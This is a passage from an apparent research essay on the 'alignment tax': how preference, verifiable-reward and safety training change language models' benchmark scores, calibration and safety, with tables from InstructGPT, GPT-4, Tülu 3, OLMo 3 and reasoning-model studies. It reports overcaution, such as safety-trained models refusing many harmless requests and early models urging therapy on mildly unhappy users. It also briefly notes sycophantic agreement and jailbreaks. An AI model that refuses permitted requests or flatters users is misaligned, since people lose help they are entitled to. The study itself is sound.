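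That is a reasonable argument about knowledge, but a small amount of training can still change behavior a lot. Plain PPO used a similarly small amount and halved the largest model's zero-shot DROP score. The argument would also be weaker for a model whose developers spent a much larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

The win rates give a rough estimate of how much of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT a prompt alone can close. On the reward model's scale, where a lead of 1 means winning 73% of comparisons, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 is a lead of about 1.7. Its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt is a lead of about 0.9. If leads add up, an assumption built into the scale, the prompt closed nearly half the gap.

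To find that prompt, two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two candidates. OpenAI chose the one whose answers got the highest score from the reward model. A longer search, or a different prompt for each kind of task, would probably have closed more of the gap. The remaining lead of 0.9 is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the training added beyond good prompting.

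Individual examples fit this account. In one, researchers showed both models a short program and asked the purpose of a list in it. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time, so it had some of the ability but used it unreliably. Jozdien made a similar argument on LessWrong in reply to a question about InstructGPT from rpglover64 (2023). A simple prompt got a GPT-3 base model to follow instructions, but after a few lines it began to repeat itself and make up new questions. Anthropic's coding results also fit this account, since example conversations in the prompt helped its largest base code model slightly more than RLHF did.

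To find out whether an ability is new, we would have to compare the trained model with the base model using the most effective prompt for each. To compare usability, we would give both models the plain request that an ordinary user would type. The two comparisons can give opposite results. On the sentiment test, InstructGPT's small models showed a large bonus for an ordinary user but a tax for someone who knew how to write a few-shot prompt.

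Most people gain little from an ability they can't get a model to use, so a negative tax on usability benefits them even if the training added no new abilities. It also saves them from writing a long prompt and paying to run it. A company with its own prompt writers has less to gain. If its product answers questions about documents, moving from a well-prompted GPT-3 to a model trained with plain PPO could even have made the product less accurate.

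## Scores before and after each training stage in later models

A year after InstructGPT, OpenAI again compared a base model with its RLHF version, and this time found almost no difference in average score. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives both models' scores on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the US law school admission test to three sommelier tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF doesn't significantly affect it.

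Scores on individual exams changed a lot, with 13 rising and 15 falling. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of four answers out of 30, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, a difference of eight out of 60. Because the average gives every exam equal weight, small exams can shift it noticeably. The RLHF model got three more questions right on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, and that is enough to account for the whole rise in the average. On the largest exam, which has 1,080 questions for doctors, its score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Counting every question equally, the RLHF model got about eight fewer right out of roughly 3,300, which is still close to no change.

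The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, and OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of testing them probably favored the RLHF model. The result therefore resembles Anthropic's few-shot finding for large models, and is weak evidence about the kinds of test on which InstructGPT lost most. OpenAI published a DROP score (80.9) only for the base GPT-4 model. It also kept the training method secret, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4's RLHF included pretraining text.

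### Calibration

The same report describes a loss that the exam average doesn't register. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it's right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 70%. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

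Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on half of them and gets 45 of those right, and it is 50% confident on the other half and gets 25 right. Its accuracy is 70% and its calibration error is zero. After further training, it gives the same answers but with 99% and 80% confidence. Its accuracy is still 70%, but its calibration error is now 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.20. If a company's staff check every answer below 75% confidence, they would check the 50 less confident answers before the training and none afterwards, so 25 more mistakes would get through.

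OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, using the probabilities it assigned to the answers A to D as its confidence. The base model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was significantly less calibrated.

Some of this damage is easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, describes an RLHF model that at first looked very badly calibrated. The researchers divided the model's raw scores $z_i$ for the options by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

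$$p_i\propto e^{z_i/T}$$

With $T=2.5$, a 99% confidence between two options becomes 86%. The order of the options doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't either. This one temperature largely fixed the problem on several tests, though the researchers warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that this adjustment can't repair. Asking the model for its confidence can also help. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), the confidence that GPT-4 stated in words was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction.

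It isn't clear that RLHF itself is the cause. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes most of the damage to supervised fine-tuning on instructions and finds that RLHF added little. OpenAI's before-and-after comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it can't separate their effects.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training still harms calibration because developers rarely measure it. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. SQuADv2, where InstructGPT had its largest few-shot loss, is an exception.

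### Tülu 3

GPT-4's scores cover only the start and end of post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports scores after each stage for models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The stages were SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The results tables leave out the base models, so they show the separate effects of DPO and RLVR but not the total tax.

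Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR:

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 / 64.7 / 65.1 | 72.6 / 76.2 / 76.2 | 77.5 / 79.6 / 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 |
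| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 |
| DROP | 61.3 / 62.5 / 62.6 | 77.2 / 74.1 / 74.3 | not reported |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 48.6 / 46.3 / 46.5 | 55.7 / 55.4 / 55.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 / 83.9 / 83.9 | 92.9 / 92.4 / 92.4 | 95.7 / 97.2 / 95.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 / 87.2 / 85.5 | 94.4 / 89.0 / 88.3 | 87.7 / 85.5 / 86.7 |

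DPO raised the average score at every model size, but much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's. This benchmark measures preference, so preference training improves it, as expected. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 43% of the average gain at 8 billion parameters, 54% at 70 billion and 89% at 405 billion. Without it, the average gains are 2.6, 1.8 and 0.3 points.

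Some capability scores fell at the DPO stage. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on DROP, one of InstructGPT's main tests, and 2.3 on PopQA. The largest model lost 3.5 points on MATH, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the test has 5,000 problems. The smallest model lost 2.3 points on HumanEval, but that is fewer than four of the test's 164 problems. Safety scores also fell at all three sizes, so this preference training did not improve every measure of alignment.

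These losses don't vary with model size as Anthropic's results would predict. The 8-billion-parameter model gained on DROP, while the 70-billion-parameter model lost. The losses are also much smaller than InstructGPT's. Part of the DROP loss could again come from the form of the answers, since Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparison to formatting failures and repetition.

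Preference training can also make a model's answers less varied. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question. All ten said much the same thing on 0% of questions for one base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO, but on only 0.5% for Tülu 3.

### Adding problems with checkable answers

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's result with the known answer. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. In the version used for OLMo 3, a later family of open models, the language model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training then makes the right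 answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the training program discards the group.

RLVR trains skills that the benchmarks test. The RLVR data for Tülu 3 consisted of three sets named after GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. On the 8-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised the combined score on those three benchmarks by 6.3 points and lowered the combined score on the other nine by 1.5. All of the improvement in the average therefore came from tests that RLVR targeted. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports notable gains from RLVR.

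The change in score from the base model to the final model is now a sum:

$$\text{final}-\text{base}=\Delta_{\text{SFT}}+\Delta_{\text{preference}}+\Delta_{\text{RLVR}}$$

Comparing only a model's SFT and final scores can hide a drop during preference training. The largest Tülu 3 model's MATH score, for example, fell by 3.5 points during DPO and then rose by 7.4 during RLVR, so the final model beat the SFT model by 3.9 points.

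The earlier stages targeted benchmark skills too. Lambert and colleagues generated about 30,000 SFT examples covering 25 kinds of constraint from IFEval, along with about 220,000 mathematics problems. The DPO prompts also included mathematics, programming and precise instructions. In 2022, OpenAI's demonstrations and comparisons mostly represented what customers asked for. Two years later, a developer who saw a score fall could add data for that skill at any suitable stage, so the final scores are poor evidence about the tax.

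### OLMo 3

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used the same three stages for four models, two that reason at length before answering ("Think") and two that answer directly ("Instruct"). They tested the base models on a separate set of tests, so there is again no base score to compare with the SFT score. Each cell below gives SFT, DPO and final scores. For Think 32B, the final score is for version 3.1, which had about three times as many reinforcement learning steps as 3.0.

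| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 78.1 | 7.2 / 20.4 / 32.5 | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 |
| MATH | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.2 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.3 | 20.0 / 18.8 / 29.5 | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 |
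| IFEval | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 93.8 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 30.0 / 28.3 / 41.6 | 37.0 / 34.4 / 68.1 | 27.4 / 29.3 / 32.3 | 29.7 / 36.3 / 39.7 |
| PopQA | 20.8 / 24.7 / 23.7 | 33.1 / 37.0 / 30.9 | 16.5 / 20.7 / 14.1 | 23.7 / 28.5 / 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 69.1 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 |

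DPO raised most scores, but both Think models got worse at following precise instructions, as measured by IFEval, and Think 7B lost two points on MATH. Ettinger and colleagues tested the same model repeatedly and found a standard deviation of about 0.25 points for MATH and 0.9 for IFEval, so the MATH loss is well outside the noise. The size of Think 32B's IFEval loss is less certain, because a second table in the same report shows a drop of 1.4 points (from 83.7 to 82.3) instead of 3.3. In each case, the final model scored higher than the SFT model, so comparing only those two models would miss the losses after DPO.

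Reinforcement learning also lowered some scores. In all four models, PopQA scores rose by about four or five points with DPO and then fell with reinforcement learning. Instruct 7B ended below its SFT score. The scorer accepts the expected answer anywhere in the output, so a change in output length could explain some of this. AlpacaEval scores fell in three of the four models, and Think 32B ended with the same score it had before DPO. Capability training can therefore lower preference scores, the reverse of the alignment tax.

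The stage names are also misleading if we want to compare OLMo 3 with InstructGPT. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately used DPO, the "preference" stage, to improve capabilities, including reasoning. For the Think models, the preferred answer to each prompt came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody judged the individual pairs, since the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer would usually be better. The Instruct models also learned from pairs that a judge model had scored. The reinforcement learning stage, though named for "verifiable" rewards, included ordinary chat, for which another language model rated the answers, so part of that stage rewarded something close to preference.

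The improvement seems to come from the contrast between the two answers. When the researchers fine-tuned a development version of Think 7B on the preferred answers alone, all ten scores compared fell, and the average dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The model's IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 76.0 with fine-tuning and to 75.2 with DPO, even though Qwen3 32B itself scores 87.4.

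### Isolating the preference stage

To find the effect of preference training in such a pipeline, a developer has to run the pipeline twice, with and without that stage, and keep everything else the same. Ettinger and colleagues came close to this with Think 7B:

| Training | Average of ten tests | IFEval | BigBenchHard (reasoning) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
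| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 83.7 | 48.6 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 42.7 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 50.2 |

The last two rows differ mainly in whether the model went through DPO, and including it raised the average by 2.2 points. Eight of the ten scores rose, and two fell by half a point or less. On IFEval, DPO alone lowered the score by two points, but the difference was only 0.5 after RLVR, so the later stage recovered most of the loss. On BigBenchHard, DPO alone did not improve the score, yet the model that had it gained 3.6 points more by the end. The effect of a stage thus depends on the stages that follow, and subtracting neighboring columns in a results table can miss this.

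This is good evidence that the DPO stage in OLMo 3 had a negative tax on these tests. It comes from a single run at one size, and the two RLVR runs used slightly different problems, because the researchers removed from each run the problems that were already easy for its starting model. They report that the choice of problems made little difference to the SFT model. The larger limitation is that the pairs were meant to teach reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how training the same model towards the answers people like would affect its scores.

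Another option is to put preference training last, which means no later stage can make up for a loss it causes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model that went through SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use before RLHF, with a judge model supplying the preferences. The team put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to exploit. RLHF raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

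Three search tests have scores immediately before and after RLHF. One didn't change, one fell by 0.1 points and the third, Seal-0, fell from 54.0 to 51.4, which is about three of its 111 questions. That suggests a small tax or none on searching. For the other capabilities, at least one other training stage came between the last earlier score and RLHF. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, fell from 67.8 to 65.6 after the coding stage, but either the search stage or RLHF could have caused the drop. Chang and colleagues mostly measured each stage on the tests it was meant to improve, which is much better for finding gains than losses. They acknowledge that the order of the stages doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters.

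The missing base scores also matter, because SFT can raise or lower scores. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its base model. The general instruction datasets Alpaca and UltraChat usually raised scores. FLAN, the collection of public language tasks that OpenAI had compared with InstructGPT, lowered most of them. The datasets that helped most were generally those whose text the base model could already predict well. The tests were mainly zero-shot, so some of the gains probably came from learning what kind of answer was expected.

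A better experiment would start with one model that had finished its capability training and train copies of it on pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness. In pairs about mathematics or code, both answers would be equally correct, so that the ranking couldn't teach the tested skill. The researchers would repeat the training with several random seeds, then test the base model, the starting model and the trained copies on the same questions, with and without worked examples. The questions would include the reading and translation tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell most.

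In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) present a family of open Swiss models in which DPO comes after RLVR. They released the 8-billion-parameter model as it stood after each stage, so outside researchers could run SQuADv2, DROP and French translation on the versions before and after DPO without training anything. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists similar checkpoints for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, including an OLMo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Researchers could use that model to measure the effect of verifiable rewards without SFT or DPO in between.

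## The cost of safety training measured separately

Developers trained for several goals at once in both the experiments that found an alignment tax and those that found a bonus. OpenAI put helpfulness first and didn't train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, so its benchmark losses come mostly from training for helpfulness. Anthropic found its bonus in models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so gains from the helpfulness data could hide losses from the harmlessness data.

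### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately, so they could test how far the two conflict. They trained reward models on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, keeping the total at about 42,000 comparisons, and tested each model on both kinds. Reward models trained on only one kind scored far below chance on the other.

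A reward model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would pick the less harmful of two replies about half the time. One that does much worse must have learned to prefer something that is more common in harmful replies. For example, when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, a reward model trained only on helpfulness probably prefers the reply with the better plan.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first classify a request as harmful or harmless and then score the answer accordingly, which larger models should do better. Larger models were indeed less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter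 one. This is a reason to expect safety training to reduce performance less in large models, but the experiment tested only how well reward models judge answers and did not measure benchmark scores.

The conflict also appeared in the language models. Earlier in the project, many of them recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" gets a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data mostly covered what to avoid and gave little guidance on better replies. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. HellaSwag and MMLU don't test replies to unhappy users, so a model with this fault could still score well on both.

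*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) found the same balancing problem when it varied the share of unsafe prompts in a fixed amount of mid-training data from 0 to 100%. Of the five mixtures tested, only the one with 25% kept successful attacks below 9%, refusals of harmless requests below 10% and general ability above 81%. The researchers chose these limits, and different ones might have favored another mixture.

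### Adding safety data to helpfulness training

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) comes closest to measuring the cost of safety training separately. It compares a model trained with RLHF only for helpfulness to two models that also had safety training. The largest models were about the size of GPT-4, though trained on much less varied data. For one of the safety-trained models, annotators rated answers to safety-related prompts, and OpenAI added these ratings to the helpfulness data. The added ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

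For the other, a language model answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses or criticizes the user. The total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from the helpfulness-only reward model, the $\phi_i$ are mostly the probabilities of "yes", and the weights $w_i$ make good refusals outscore bad ones on harmful requests and make helpful answers outscore refusals on harmless ones.

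| Measure (%) | Helpfulness only | With human safety data | With rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| Lambada | 90.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| HellaSwag | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 38.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| Safe answers to unsafe WildChat prompts | 69.3 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused (human evaluation) | 1.9 | 15.3 | 3.0 |

Safety training made the models much safer and hardly changed the four capability scores. The largest drop, 1.5 points on MMLU, is within the noise. However, the model trained on human safety data refused about one harmless request in seven, as the last row shows. A commenter on LessWrong had this loss in mind when asking whether refusals count against capability. The rule-based version avoided most of these refusals, so the loss depended on how OpenAI taught safety.

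An earlier version trained on the human data refused every harmless request in OpenAI's evaluation set. The researchers traced this to the training data, where only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad answer. They had to add low-ranked refusals and train again.

None of OpenAI's four capability tests requires the model to follow detailed instructions or answer questions about a passage, but Sun and colleagues found much larger losses on such instructions when they trained finished chat models on safety data alone. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1.1 points on MMLU but 10.2 on IFEval, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.5 and 7.0. With DPO, Llama lost 4.9 and 26.1 points, while Qwen lost about one point or less on each. A flat MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that safety training has not reduced a model's other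 abilities.

*Tülu 3* reports that removing safety data from supervised fine-tuning lowered the safety average but left most skills about the same. The rest of the fine-tuning data included a lot of mathematics and precise instructions, which may have protected those skills from any damage by the safety data.

### Safety training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training seems to affect them more than other models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the parameters of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, separately with two datasets. In SafeChain, a long chain of thought comes before each response, while in DirectRefusal the same short thought comes before every refusal. To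 measure harmfulness, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

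Training on a thousand DirectRefusal examples almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model's average accuracy eight points below that of the Qwen model it came from, more than erasing the gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by seven points and only halved the harmful answers. The AIME figures are rough because the contest has just 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is three problems, but the model also solved 21 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

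Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, tested only on GPQA, each lost about 15 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effects were less consistent. DeepSeek's model lost only one point, and Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, which contradicts the paper's general claim that either dataset can restore safety.

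The short, fixed thoughts in DirectRefusal may have trained the model to reason less on every task, including mathematics. If so, part of the loss comes from the form of the examples and has little to do with refusing. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would have tested this. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so short thoughts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

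### Replies that claim little or no cost

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the remedies tried so far reduce the tax but leave a slight drop. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) claim to have done better in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They used the same DirectRefusal data on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning again made the models safer and worse at reasoning. With LoRA, the models became about as safe and stayed close to their original scores on AIME, GPQA and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming scores, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

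Xue and Mirzasoleiman use a very restrictive version of LoRA, in which the change to each layer's grid of weights must be a single column multiplied by a single row. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. They argue that refusing is a simple enough behavior to fit into such a small change, while ordinary fine-tuning also alters many directions that reasoning depends on. Since both methods used the same examples, the data alone can't explain the losses in reasoning.

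They tested direct harmful requests but not jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also found that LoRA stopped working when they applied it to an ordinary chat model and tried to preserve its instruction following. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on safety data with LoRA lowered Llama's IFEval score from 67.3 to 51.2, a larger drop than with ordinary fine-tuning, and that adding DPO with LoRA lowered it to 16.8.

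*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that its method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The method uses reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring whether the model recognizes a harmful request, avoids harmful content, answers consistently with its reasoning and offers useful advice. It also mixes in mathematics and programming problems and uses a form of gradient projection to protect reasoning. Average scores on five capability tests rose by 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 at 7 billion and rose by 0.5 at 14 billion. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, MMLU, the only capability score the paper compares, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

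The 7-billion-parameter model shows what these averages leave out:

| Measure (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.8 | 33.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 4.7 | 47.7 |

The LiveCodeBench score fell by six points, which could be chance on a small test but hardly supports a claim that the tax is gone. The refusal rate on harmless prompts rose tenfold, which is a bigger problem, although these prompts are meant to look harmful, like a question about how to kill a Python process, and the rate in everyday use would be much lower. Extra training on harmless requests brought the rate on these prompts down to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. Judging by its safety scores, however, the model in the capability comparison did not have this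 extra training, so the lower refusal rate and the good capability scores that *SAVeR²* reports seem to belong to two different models.

The mathematics and programming problems also mask losses caused by the safety data, just as helpfulness data could in Anthropic's mixture. When the researchers left those problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on MATH-500 and 30.1 on LiveCodeBench, 2 and 10 points below its starting scores. A developer may not care, since mixing in such problems is a good remedy. But the fairer baseline is a model trained on the same problems without the safety data, which a competitor could build.

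Two other recent results have less bearing on how much safety training reduces capability. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports higher scores on four reasoning tests after adding one component to its safety training, but it compares two safety-trained models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes filtering ordinary post-training data, which made four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters easier to defend against attacks and left their capability scores about the same. Removing bad examples may improve safety somewhat with little loss of capability, but this result doesn't measure how much teaching a model to refuse reduces its capability.

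### Did the models become better aligned?

A tax is the price of something, and most benchmark comparisons don't check what the developer got for it. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this on three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and on Llama-7B. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, then applied either PPO or DPO. The changes below are relative to the base models, averaged over all four and both methods:

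| Property | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | failing to call an immoral action immoral | 31% better |
| Toxicity | worst of five continuations of a provocative text | about none |
| Stereotypical bias | agreeing with a stereotype | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | 25% worse |
| Privacy | revealing private information | 12% worse |

On this evidence, general preference data improved one of five properties that people might expect from an aligned model and harmed three. However, the models may have done better on ethics and worse on bias only because they learned to say "yes" more often. In the ethics test, the researchers asked whether an action is against human morality, and "yes" was always right because all 983 actions were immoral. In the bias test, they asked whether the model agrees with a stereotype, so "yes" was always wrong.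 Li and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had learned to recognize wrongdoing.

The loss of truthfulness is harder to dismiss, though Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF raised large models' scores on the same multiple-choice test, and that the gain grew with model size. Li and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models, but the Anthropic result is evidence against that for truthfulness. They also trace most of the loss to supervised fine-tuning, a stage that Anthropic left out.

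InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, but it was less toxic only when told to be respectful, and it was no less biased. With that instruction, it favored one sentence in each pair more strongly, which counts as more bias on the bias tests.

Worse gender bias scores after RLHF may be a side effect of a general increase in the model's confidence. Bai and colleagues found that their large RLHF models had gender biases similar to those of a base model sampled at a lower temperature, a setting that makes likely outputs even more likely. If a model assigns 60% probability to one sentence of a pair and 40% to the other, halving the temperature changes this to 69% and 31%, which worsens the bias score even though the same sentence is still favored.

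### Separating the two kinds of training

To measure the cost of safety training properly, researchers would start with one base model and produce three trained versions of it, one for helpfulness only, one for safety only and one for both. They would then give all four the same tests. Suppose the scores on DROP were as follows:

| | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Without helpfulness training | 60 | 58 |
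| With helpfulness training | 66 | 59 |

Comparing the base model with the model trained for both helpfulness and safety, as Anthropic did, gives an alignment tax of one point. Safety training alone lowers the score by two points, but adding it to helpfulness training lowers the score by seven. The seven-point drop matters most for adoption, because a competitor could skip safety training and sell the helpfulness-only model, which scores 66. The larger drop after helpfulness training would mean that the two kinds of training interfere with each other, which can't be detected by comparing only two models.

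If the combined version trains on all of both datasets, it trains for longer than the others, and the extra training could lower its scores by itself. If it trains on half of each, as in Anthropic's experiment with reward models, it gets less of each kind of data than the model trained on that kind alone. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the amount of training affects the results. The safety-only model would also need worked examples in its prompts, since it would never have learned to follow instructions and could fail a zero-shot test for that reason alone.

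The tests should cover reading, translation and following precise instructions, along with harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. Each version needs the safety tests because training for helpfulness can change safety. In OpenAI's experiments with rule-based rewards, reinforcement learning on helpfulness data alone made the model somewhat safer, perhaps because the data encouraged politeness.

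Existing studies each cover part of this design. OpenAI compared a model trained for helpfulness alone with one trained for both helpfulness and safety, but had no safety-only model. Huang and colleagues added safety training to models that had already had several other kinds of training. Li and colleagues started from base models but trained them only on a mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic collected the two sets separately, so repeating Li and colleagues' training on each set alone would supply the missing helpfulness-only and safety-only models, at least at small sizes.
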